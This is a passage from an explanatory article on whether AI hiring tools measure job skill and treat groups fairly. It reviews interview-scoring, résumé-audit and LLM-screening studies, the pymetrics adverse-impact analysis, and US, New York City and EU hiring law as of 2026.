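| Insurance customer service | Supervisor's rating after three months | 180 | 0.23 |

The average correlation between scores and performance, weighted by the number of people, is 0.24. If both follow a bell curve, 58% of people in the top half of scores would perform better than average, compared with 42% of people in the bottom half. A correlation of this size is useful to an employer with thousands of applicants, but it leaves much uncertainty about any one of them.

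The similar results for sales, customer surveys and supervisors' ratings are encouraging. If the scores had predicted only supervisors' ratings, the scores and the ratings might both have reflected a liking for articulate people. Customers may share that liking, but it is less likely to explain revenue unless being articulate helps to sell insurance, in which case it is part of the skill.

The figure of 0.24 may be too low for applicants in general. In four of the five groups, the company had interviewed people before hiring them, and hiring narrows the range of scores. Liff and colleagues didn't correct for this because they lacked details of how each company had used the scores. On the other hand, a vendor can choose which of its clients to study, and the paper doesn't explain how the vendor chose these five.

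Liff and colleagues compare their result with a meta-analysis of structured interviews scored by people, which found an average uncorrected correlation of 0.32. The comparison is indirect because the jobs and applicants differed. Nobody rated the interviews at the five companies by hand, so the study can't show whether people would have predicted performance better from the same answers.

The results also don't show that the scores predict equally well for different groups, or that each competency matters separately. A single score for speaking clearly might have predicted performance just as well. Liff and colleagues expect newer language models to raise accuracy, but that will help employers only to the extent that the ratings reflect skill at work.

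### Recruiters and software on the same interviews

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, compared human and software scoring directly, which Liff and colleagues could not do. They advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. Both a commercial AI tool and professional recruiters then scored 1,019 recorded interviews using the same criteria.

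The tool closely resembles HireVue's. It scores transcripts with a model built on RoBERTa and covers several of the same competencies. The researchers also thank Josh Liff for feedback.

The tool's scores correlated with the recruiters' at 0.43, well below the 0.66 that Liff and colleagues found with their own raters. On average, the tool scored women 0.25 standard deviations higher than men, while the recruiters scored them 0.11 lower. The tool also scored Black and Hispanic applicants higher than white and Asian applicants, while the recruiters did the opposite. The share of women on a shortlist based on the tool's scores would have been over 10 percentage points higher than on one based on the recruiters' scores.

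About a year later, the researchers looked up applicants on LinkedIn to see whether they had a new job or role, whether those who had been unemployed had found work, and how senior their latest position was. The tool's scores were generally at least twice as predictive of these outcomes as the recruiters' scores.

Part of the reason may be that the recruiters were inconsistent. Their scores varied with the time of day, and their judgement of the first answer influenced how they judged later ones. They also used a narrow range of scores, which made it harder to tell applicants apart. *Use of artificial intelligence in leadership competency development and selection* (2026) found that people who assessed managers' written exercises also used a narrow range, while an AI model's scores were more spread out.

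However, a new job reflects another employer's decision rather than how well someone works, and that employer probably held an interview too. A tool that recognises people who interview well would predict this outcome even if interviewing well had nothing to do with programming. Other employers may also have used the same tool, since over 60% of the 100 largest US companies used the platform. Seniority has a different weakness, because applicants who were already senior may have talked like senior people.

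The outcomes therefore support the claim that the tool extracts more career-relevant information from an interview than these recruiters did. They don't show whether the tool or the recruiters were fairer to women. To determine that, the researchers would need to compare how women and men with the same score later performed.

Dropouts also complicate the group comparison. Only 40% of applicants invited to a recorded interview completed it, compared with 68% of those invited to a live online one. In a control group asked only to confirm their interest, 85% did so. Women were about 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview. If the women who stayed were more confident speakers than those who left, the average score for women would be higher than if all the women who applied had been interviewed.

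Avery and colleagues mention two other recent experiments, by Jabarian and Henkel and by Aka and colleagues, in which an AI agent talked to applicants in real time. People still evaluated the applicants in both experiments, so they tested AI interviewing rather than automated scoring.

### English scores for answers in German

In 2021 the journalist Hilke Schellmann ran a much simpler test on an interview tool that scored applicants' competency in English. Instead of answering its questions, she read aloud from the German Wikipedia article on psychometrics. The tool gave her 6 out of 9 for English, as she and Sheridan Wall reported in *MIT Technology Review*.

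One such case disproves the claim that a good score requires good English, though measuring how often this happens would take a large sample. It also shows that the tool had no effective check for whether it had understood the applicant. The likely explanation is that speech-recognition software set to English turns almost any speech into English words, which the model then scores as an answer.

Schellmann's test can't show how accurate the tool is for people who answer in English. A tool that gives scores to answers in another language may still rank English answers correctly. The test also can't show bias against any group, because Schellmann didn't compare groups.

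Speech recognition handles some applicants' accents badly, and a tool that can't detect a useless transcript will score theirs anyway. This is a problem even if no serious applicant would answer in German. An employer that tests a tool with actors speaking in different accents before buying it could add recordings of nonsense and other languages. If the tool gave these about the same scores as real answers, the employer would know that its scores meant little.

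## Evidence from résumé and profile scoring

Employers also score applicants on documents, such as résumés and LinkedIn profiles. Researchers can reformat or reword a document without changing anything about the person it describes. This lets them test a scoring tool without knowing how good anyone is at a job.

### An audit of two personality tools

In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022), Rhea, Markey and colleagues tested two commercial tools, Humantic AI and Crystal, between November 2020 and September 2021. Both tools compute personality scores from a résumé or a LinkedIn profile, and employers can use the scores to rank candidates. Both report the four traits of DiSC, a commercial personality test: dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. Humantic AI also scores the Big Five. The DiSC website advises against using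 DiSC to screen job applicants.

The researchers recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University, of whom 89 supplied a résumé and 92 a LinkedIn profile. They scored different versions of each person's documents and calculated the rank correlation between the versions' scores, which is 1 when both versions put people in the same order. They required a correlation of at least 0.90 for every trait. In a standard textbook, Nunnally and Bernstein call 0.90 the "bare minimum" for tests used to make decisions about individuals, and recommend 0.95.

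| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 or higher |
| LinkedIn link added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile used instead of the résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |
| Same résumé scored again a month later | No change | 0.96 or higher |
| LinkedIn profile scored again 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

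(The Humantic AI figures for LinkedIn profiles against résumés cover the 27 people whose original résumés didn't mention LinkedIn.)

For Crystal, the file formats were PDF and plain text. Dominance (0.82) and influence (0.83) fell short of the standard, while conscientiousness (0.91) and steadiness (0.92) just met it. Two people's steadiness scores still rose from about 30 to about 60 when the résumé was a PDF, and two others' fell by about half.

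Humantic AI handled file formats well, but when a résumé contained a LinkedIn link, the software took information from the LinkedIn profile and apparently ignored the résumé. It also stored the link with any email address in the document. When the researchers later submitted documents containing only one of those addresses, they got the same personality scores as before. In one case, the software linked a participant's LinkedIn profile to the email address of someone the participant had listed as a reference.

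### Unstable scores and stable but invalid ones

Crystal's dominance scores from résumés and from LinkedIn correlated at 0.23. If both measured dominance equally well and their errors were unrelated, each would correlate with dominance at only 0.48, the square root of 0.23. Whatever the pattern of errors, they couldn't both correlate with it at more than 0.79. One of them might still be a good measure, since a low correlation doesn't show which source is inaccurate. But both tools let employers compare a candidate scored from a résumé with one scored from LinkedIn, and the scores are too inconsistent for that.

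The 0.90 standard is strict. HireVue's interview scores, which correlated at 0.72 between two interviews, would also fail it. But people say different things in a second interview, whereas a résumé saved in another format has the same content. A correlation of 0.82 is therefore a more serious problem for Crystal than 0.72 is for HireVue.

Passing these tests wouldn't have shown that the tools measure personality. A program that scored people by the length of their university's name would give nearly the same result for every version of a person's documents. The interview model for emotional stability had the same problem, since its scores were consistent but hardly agreed with self-reports.

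Rhea and colleagues didn't compare the scores with personality questionnaires or job performance, and they didn't test for discrimination in hiring. Their sample was small and unusually uniform. Some comparisons, including those for Crystal's file formats and Humantic AI's LinkedIn links, involved a delay of about four months, so software updates may explain part of the differences. Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate, but the researchers declined because they wanted to stay independent.

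The audit tested software that is now more than five years old. Neither company disclosed when it updated its models, so the audit can't show how well their current products work. An employer considering either tool would have to repeat the tests, which cost the researchers about $3,000 in subscriptions.

### Scoring without an employer's labels

An employer can also give résumés to a general-purpose language model, the kind behind chatbots, and ask which candidate is better. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that many organisations do this, although business secrecy makes reliable figures hard to find.

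Such an employer never explicitly chooses a target or records a label, but the model still has a target of a kind. Its developers trained it to predict text and then to produce answers that people or other models rated highly. That training shapes what the model treats as a good candidate, and the employer's prompt narrows it further. "Who is better qualified?" and "Who would stay longest?" imply different targets, and the employer may not notice that it has chosen between them.

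Rewording the same question can change a model's accuracy. When Castleman and colleagues rephrased their instructions by hand, the share of correct choices by Google's Gemma 3 12B fell from 96% to 69%, while GPT-5's stayed at 94%.

Without labels, the employer can't calculate held-out accuracy or test the model for measurement bias. It needs some other way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Résumé pairs with a known answer

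Castleman and colleagues constructed pairs of résumés so that they would know which candidate was better without needing hiring records. They took 186 real job advertisements and listed the required and preferred qualifications in each. For every job, a language model wrote a basic résumé that met exactly the requirements. The model then added one to three preferred qualifications to make a stronger candidate, or removed one to three required ones to make a weaker candidate. The better candidate in each pair therefore had every qualification the other had, plus at least one more.

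They also made equally qualified pairs by rewording a résumé and giving the two versions different signals of race and gender. The models could choose either candidate or abstain, and abstaining was the right answer for these pairs.

| Model | Correct choice, one qualification apart | Correct choice, three apart | Abstained on equal pairs (software engineers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
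| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |

(The ranges reflect which of two language models wrote the résumés.)

Llama 3.3 70B did very well on equal pairs, but it also abstained on many pairs where one candidate was better. Llama 3.1 8B nearly always chose a candidate, whether or not one was better. For the typical model, 93% of the errors on unequal pairs were abstentions, and the other 7% were choices of the weaker candidate. An abstention does little harm if a recruiter then reads both résumés.

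The models date from July 2024 to September 2025, so even the newest is more than a year old. Larger and newer models generally did better in the study, and current ones may do better still. But the results on artificial résumés probably overstate the models' accuracy. When the researchers adapted real résumés posted on Reddit, the share of correct choices fell by 9 percentage points on average.

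Some of the "errors" are also debatable. One pair differed only in a sentence claiming "technical curiosity and passion" for new technology, and six of nine models abstained. A sensible recruiter might ignore that sentence too. In another pair, one candidate had a computer science degree and the other listed no education, and seven of eight models abstained. But the job asked for a degree "or equivalent practical experience", which the second candidate may have had.

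Castleman and colleagues call the share of correct choices "criterion validity", but their test measures only whether a model can match a résumé to a job advertisement. It doesn't compare the model's choices with a later outcome such as job performance. They accept that this ability is necessary for a good screening tool but not sufficient. If the advertisement lists the wrong requirements, a model that follows it perfectly will select unsuitable candidates.

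### Which equal candidates the models chose

When only names signalled race and gender, the models chose white men, white women, Black men and Black women over equally qualified rivals at similar rates, between 10% and 12%. When résumés mentioned awards or organisations for a particular group, the rates were 14% for white men, 22% for white women, 24% for Black men and 25% for Black women.

The averages hide large differences between models. For nurse practitioner jobs, GPT-4o mini chose the Black candidate in 42% of equal pairs and the white candidate in 21%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained in 98%. When the researchers forced a choice, models generally selected white men least often, but GPT-5 selected all groups at nearly the same rate.

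Castleman and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected for earlier bias against women and Black candidates, but their experiment can't test this. The awards are also an imperfect signal, because an award from a professional association may look like a small achievement, and one reserved for white men would look odd.

### Layout, wording and AI-written prose

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, tested whether changing a résumé's style changes how a model ranks it. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each candidate's résumé in five ways. One version had padding, one used paragraphs in place of bullet points, one was polished like AI-written prose, and one imitated the jumbled text that software sometimes extracts from a file. An automatic check removed versions that changed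 the facts.

Chen and Xiao tested six language models. The best, Llama 3.1 8B, scored the stronger candidate higher in 78% of pairs, but 30% of its decisions changed when the presentation changed. The other models changed 29% to 46% of their decisions. Some of these changes are minor, because Chen and Xiao count a tie that becomes a preference as a change, and about a fifth of their pairs were candidates designed to be equally strong. The models are also small and date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about the best current ones.

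In the study, a simple keyword-matching method gave stable but poor scores. It changed only 4% of its decisions, but it scored the stronger candidate higher in just 49% of pairs.

Applicants increasingly use language models to write their résumés. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. Several models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, based on the rest of its contents. A model then compared its own summary with the original and picked one as the stronger.

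After the researchers controlled for length, vocabulary, tone and other features of the text, the larger models still favoured their own summaries over human ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o's gap, the largest, is equivalent to choosing its own summary in about 91% of pairs and the human one in 9%. These controls can't capture everything that makes a summary good, so the researchers also asked people to judge a sample. The three models they checked this way tended to choose their own summaries even where people preferred the human ones.

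The models may largely be responding to a style that AI-written texts share, so "self-preference" may not be the best name for this effect. GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own by 39 points. After adjustment, most preferences between AI-written summaries were small. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) likewise reports a preference for particular models' output that doesn't depend on the candidate's quality.

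Whatever its cause, the preference can produce measurement bias. If older applicants use AI writing tools less often, they will get lower scores than equally qualified younger ones, even if the model is never given anyone's age. The effect may be smaller in practice than in the experiment, because the models were given only the summaries, with no job description to compare them with.

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text reduced the gap from 82 to 61 points for GPT-4o and from 79 to 30 for Llama 3.3 70B. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote reduced it to 30 points for GPT-4o and 23 for Llama.

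The vote is less impressive than it looks, because even if the two extra votes were coin tosses, they would halve GPT-4o's gap, from 82 to 41 points. They would also halve its preference for better candidates, so an employer that adopts this remedy should check that the combined system still favours stronger résumés.

### What name-swapping experiments detect

Name-swapping experiments are older than language models. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Those with distinctively white names got about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. A 2022 study by Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points.

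*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used 14 language models in place of employers. Each model decided whether to call back the candidates in 24,024 pairs that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. The 13 later models either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black names by up to 3 points. Most of the later models also favoured women, while GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

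Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and attribute it to changes in how developers train them. But only one of their models dates from 2023, so they have little evidence of how earlier models behaved.

A model can also make many arbitrary decisions even when the average gap is small. With Llama 3.1 8B, changing the name changed the decision in 15% of pairs. Most of these changes cancelled out, leaving an average gap of 3 points.

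The result can depend on how researchers ask the question. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study in which Vohra and Ravikiran swapped names in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant effect after correction for the number of tests. Having the models rank applicants instead of rating them made about as much difference as the demographic signals did. Names are also an imprecise signal. *AgentFairBench* (2026) points out that some names indicate race more clearly than others, and that names also suggest social class.

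Swapping the names on résumés shows whether a model treats otherwise identical applications differently. It can't detect bias that works through the rest of the résumé, such as the penalty for women's colleges in Amazon's model. It also can't show whether the decisions are good, because a model that approves everyone would pass the test.

The other tests have similar gaps, as the last column of this table illustrates.

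| Test | What changes | What a good model does | A poor model that could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name swap | The name | Makes the same decision | One that approves everyone |
| New presentation | Wording or layout | Makes the same decision | One that looks only at the applicant's postcode |
| Added qualification | One relevant fact | Prefers the candidate who has it | One that counts phrases from the job advertisement |

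To check their method, Chen and Xiao wrote a simple program that counts matching phrases and years of experience. It ranked every pair correctly and never changed a decision, because they had built the résumés from the same phrases. A real applicant could score highly on such a program by copying the job advertisement.

The call centre needs evidence from the job to find out whether a model's scores reflect skill. It could have the model score the résumés that its current staff submitted when they applied, then compare the scores with the grades that trained assessors give those employees' calls. A model that only rewards polished prose would be much less likely to do well on this test, unless people who write well also handle calls well.

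## Audits of selection rates, and what the law asks employers to show

Auditors of hiring software usually compare how often applicants from each group advance, which is simpler than checking whether scores reflect skill. The comparison requires only the outcomes and each applicant's group, not a measure of job performance.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the employer or its software selects. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate for the group with the highest selection rate. If the call centre invites 60 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants to a final interview, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.45 / 0.60, or 0.75.

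Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. It is a rule of thumb and not a legal limit. Small numbers can produce a low ratio by chance, so auditors often add a significance test. If the selection rates are s₁ and s₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, and p is the rate for both groups together, they calculate

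z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

If the groups had equal chances, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. In the example z is 2.1, so the gap is statistically significant. With the same rates but only 40 applicants in each group, z would be 1.3, and the auditor couldn't rule out chance.

The ratio of selection rates depends on the cut-off as well as the scores. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in two groups, but one group averages a fifth of a standard deviation lower. If the company sets a cut-off that 60% of the higher-scoring group pass, 52% of the lower-scoring group pass, and the ratio is 0.87, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If it raises the cut-off until only 10% of the higher-scoring group pass, 7% of the lower-scoring group pass, and the ratio falls to 0.69, below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

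### How pymetrics built its labels

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to about 4.2 million job applications from December 2018 to December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all of which used models from the testing company pymetrics. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. A model scored each person's play from 0 to 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. The models recommended 58% of applicants for the average position. Employers probably rejected most of the others without looking at their applications, since the average position attracted 2,404 of them.

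To train a model for a client, pymetrics used at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role as positive examples. The negative examples were random profiles from its own database, most of them probably from people who had never tried the job rather than people who had failed at it.

A model trained on such labels estimates whether a person's play looks more like the employees' or more like the database's. If the two sets of examples have equal weight in training, the ideal score for a pattern of play x is

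score(x) = E(x) / (E(x) + D(x)),

where E(x) is how common the pattern is among the chosen employees and D(x) is how common it is in the database. A score above 0.5 then means that the pattern is more common among the employees. (In practice pymetrics also adjusted its models to reduce differences between groups, which moves scores away from this ideal.)

Suppose the call centre supplies its 50 best agents, and 60% of them play a gambling game cautiously, compared with 40% of people in the database. Cautious applicants score 0.6 and the rest score 0.4, so the model recommends only the cautious ones. But no one could tell from the labels whether 60% of the company's worst agents are cautious too, which may be the case.

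Such a model therefore most directly measures how closely a person's game play resembles that of the chosen employees. The call centre could check whether this resemblance correlates with skill by asking its weaker agents to play and comparing their scores with those of its best agents.

Bommasani and colleagues studied who got a recommendation, but did not test validity. They had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so they couldn't tell whether the scores predicted performance or whether the games measured the traits they were meant to.

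### Pooled rates and single positions

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, which satisfies the four-fifths rule even though the gap is far too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published pooled results of the same kind and found no difference that would prompt scrutiny.

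Bommasani and colleagues object that US guidelines apply to each job separately. They therefore repeated the analysis for every position where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
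| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The last column corrects for running hundreds of tests, some of which would give a significant result by chance. The correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%.

The 10.6% of positions that showed adverse impact against Black applicants received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If the models for those positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications would have been recommended.

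Pooling hides such cases because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. For the first, the model recommends 42 Black and 60 white applicants, a ratio of 0.70. For the second, it recommends 57 Black and 50 white applicants. The pooled rates are 49.5% and 55%, and the ratio is 0.90, the same as in the pymetrics data.

Pooling can also create a gap that no single job has. Suppose the model for one job recommends 80% of applicants of each race, and the model for another recommends 40%. If three quarters of white applicants and a quarter of Black applicants apply for the first job, and the rest apply for the second, the pooled rates are 70% and 50%, a ratio of 0.71. An auditor needs results for each position to avoid both mistakes.

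The 10.6% figure is not a count of legal violations, because many of the applicants lived outside the United States and adverse impact is only the first step in a US discrimination case. The figure may also be too low, since only 40% of applicants reported their race and the analysis excluded positions with little data.

### The earlier audit of seven models

The company tried to remove adverse impact from each model before a client used it. In an earlier audit, which pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the training process did constrain them to avoid adverse impact.

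Both findings can be correct. The earlier researchers looked at how pymetrics built its models, while Bommasani and colleagues looked at what happened to real applicants. A model can meet a constraint when tested on the people used to develop it and still produce a gap among applicants for a particular job, because the two groups differ.

Seven models are also too few to reliably reveal a problem that affects only some models. If 10.6% of models produced adverse impact against Black applicants, an auditor who checked seven at random would have a 46% chance of finding none.

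### Rejections that follow an applicant

Applicants to pymetrics clients could play the games only once every 330 days, and the company reused their results for any further applications. If someone played badly because of illness or a faulty phone, the error could affect every application for most of a year. 42 of the models served more than one employer, so a rejection by one employer could guarantee rejection by another.

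Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied for four positions, and 4% of those who applied for ten, got no recommendations. Both rates were higher than they would have been if the decisions were independent. In the data that Kline, Rose and Walters collected with fictitious résumés, repeated rejections were about as common as would be expected if decisions were independent.

When the researchers had 495 models score the 939 applicants in the pymetrics data, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But in a more realistic simulation, where people applied only for jobs connected to their earlier applications, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

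Whether this is a fault depends on whether the scores are valid. If the games measure abilities that most of the jobs require, people who lack those abilities should fail repeatedly. But if the games measure some people badly, the same error will affect those people each time. The data can't show which explanation is correct.

### Equal rates without measurement

An impact ratio isn't enough to settle the matter either. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to the call centre, which chooses among them by one of three methods.

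| Method | Good applicants (A, B) | Selected (A, B) | Good applicants among those selected (A, B) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery for everyone | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 25, 25 | 1.00 |
| Perfect test for A, lottery for B | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 25 | 1.00 |
| Perfect test for everyone | 60, 40 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 | 0.67 |

The lottery has an ideal ratio of selection rates, although it measures nothing about the applicants. The second method also has an ideal ratio, but it rejects half the good applicants from group B and none from group A. The third method makes no mistakes, yet it breaks the four-fifths rule because a larger share of the applicants from group A happened to be good at the job.

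A low ratio, like a gap in average scores, is only a reason to investigate. An investigation may still be needed when the ratio is high, particularly if the developer trained the model to equalise selection rates, as pymetrics did.

### What US discrimination law requires

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer can break this law without intending to discriminate. Duke Power had required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991.

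The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out the three steps of such a case:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

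Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, writes that the legal question about any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. Her description fits the second step of a disparate-impact case, but a case reaches that step only if there is a disparity. An employer that hired by lottery would not have to prove that the lottery measured what the job requires, as long as its selection rates stayed equal.

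The Uniform Guidelines let an employer use evidence of criterion, content or construct validity to prove that a test is job-related, if what the test predicts, represents or measures is important to the job. To show criterion validity, a pymetrics client would have to compare its employees' scores with their job performance. A model's ability to tell current staff from random profiles is not evidence of any of the three kinds of validity.

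The Guidelines also come close to requiring a check for label bias. An employer has to describe how it observed, recorded and evaluated performance, and to examine measures such as supervisors' ratings for anything that would unfairly alter one group's results.

Professional guidance applies whether or not there is a disparity. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) published the fifth edition of its *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* in 2018, and added recommendations for AI-based assessments in 2023. These recommend that scores predict job performance or another relevant outcome, stay consistent when someone retakes the assessment, and be fair to different groups. Developers should also document their decisions well enough for others to check them. The lottery would fail the first two criteria. But SIOP's guidance is voluntary,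 and ignoring it is not in itself illegal.

### The federal position in 2026

The Trump administration wants to restrict disparate-impact claims. The president rejected broad use of them in Executive Order 14281 in April 2025, and the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in a June 2026 opinion that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional.

The opinion's main argument is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid it. Its leading example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this violated Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel also objects to the burden of validation, noting that the Guidelines list 34 essential documentation items for a criterion validity study alone.

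Under the opinion's reading of Title VII, selection procedures are presumed to be job-related. According to the Justice Department's summary, an employer needs to show only that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps to serve a valid business purpose. The applicant must prove that the practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would reduce it.

Several agencies have acted on this position:

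- OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, issued an interim rule in July 2026 that removes the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. Federal employers must still use job-related procedures based on an analysis of the job.
- The Labor Department rescinded its copy of the Guidelines, which covered federal contractors, with effect from 26 October 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework*.
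- The EEOC planned to issue a final rule rescinding its own copy in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency had sent the proposal to the White House for review.

None of this changes Title VII, and the opinion doesn't bind the courts. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that applicants and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact cases. Without the Guidelines, employers lose the standard method of defending themselves in these cases. Courts may still rely on the same validation principles, so the article advises employers to keep their records.

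The opinion has a point about the paperwork, which few small employers could manage without help. Its claim that virtually every employment practice has an adverse impact on some group is weaker. That may be true if any difference counts, but in the pymetrics data 82% of the positions tested showed no adverse impact against Black applicants, even before the correction for multiple tests. But the company had tried to prevent adverse impact, and some positions had too few applicants for a test to detect it.

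The proposed standard would also remove most of the pressure to find out whether a score measures anything. A pymetrics client could argue that planning ability is useful in most jobs, without showing that the games measure it. An applicant would then have to prove that another method works equally well, which requires data that usually only the employer and vendor have. Even with data from 4.2 million applications, Bommasani and colleagues couldn't determine whether a less discriminatory alternative existed.

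The opinion treats even a neutral-looking action as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. This may create a new risk for vendors, because training a model to shrink racial gaps could itself be unlawful. Fixing speech recognition so that it transcribes every applicant correctly would be much easier to defend, because it makes the scores more accurate.

### Mobley v. Workday

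The opinion does not cover age discrimination, which falls under a different statute. Age discrimination is central to the best-known US lawsuit over hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that its screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let the age claims proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over.

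In June 2026, the judge refused to dismiss further claims, Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. These included claims of disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law, according to Sunil (2026) in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*.

These rulings decided which claims could go forward, not whether Workday's tools are biased or valid. The case matters to vendors because it is against the company that supplied the software rather than the employers that used it. If vendors can be liable, they will have more reason to collect evidence of validity, which a single employer with a few dozen hires often can't collect.

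### New York City and the European Union

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check them every year. The employer must publish selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor can instead compare the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require evidence that the scores relate to the job. A tool that picked applicants at random would therefore meet the law's requirements, and its audit would tend to show similar selection rates across groups.

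The city's rules also allow a vendor to supply data from many employers, and the official example appears to merge that data. Bommasani and colleagues point out that an audit of merged data can miss adverse impact in individual positions, as the pooled pymetrics figures did. They recommend calculating ratios for each position. Compliance is another problem, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The missing reports don't prove that the rest broke the law, since some may not have used a covered tool.

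The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is broader. It classifies systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk and imposes duties on risk management, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

The Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, but it requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. A developer using pymetrics' method would have to state what it assumes a current employee and a random profile each represent, which would give an auditor specific assumptions to test.
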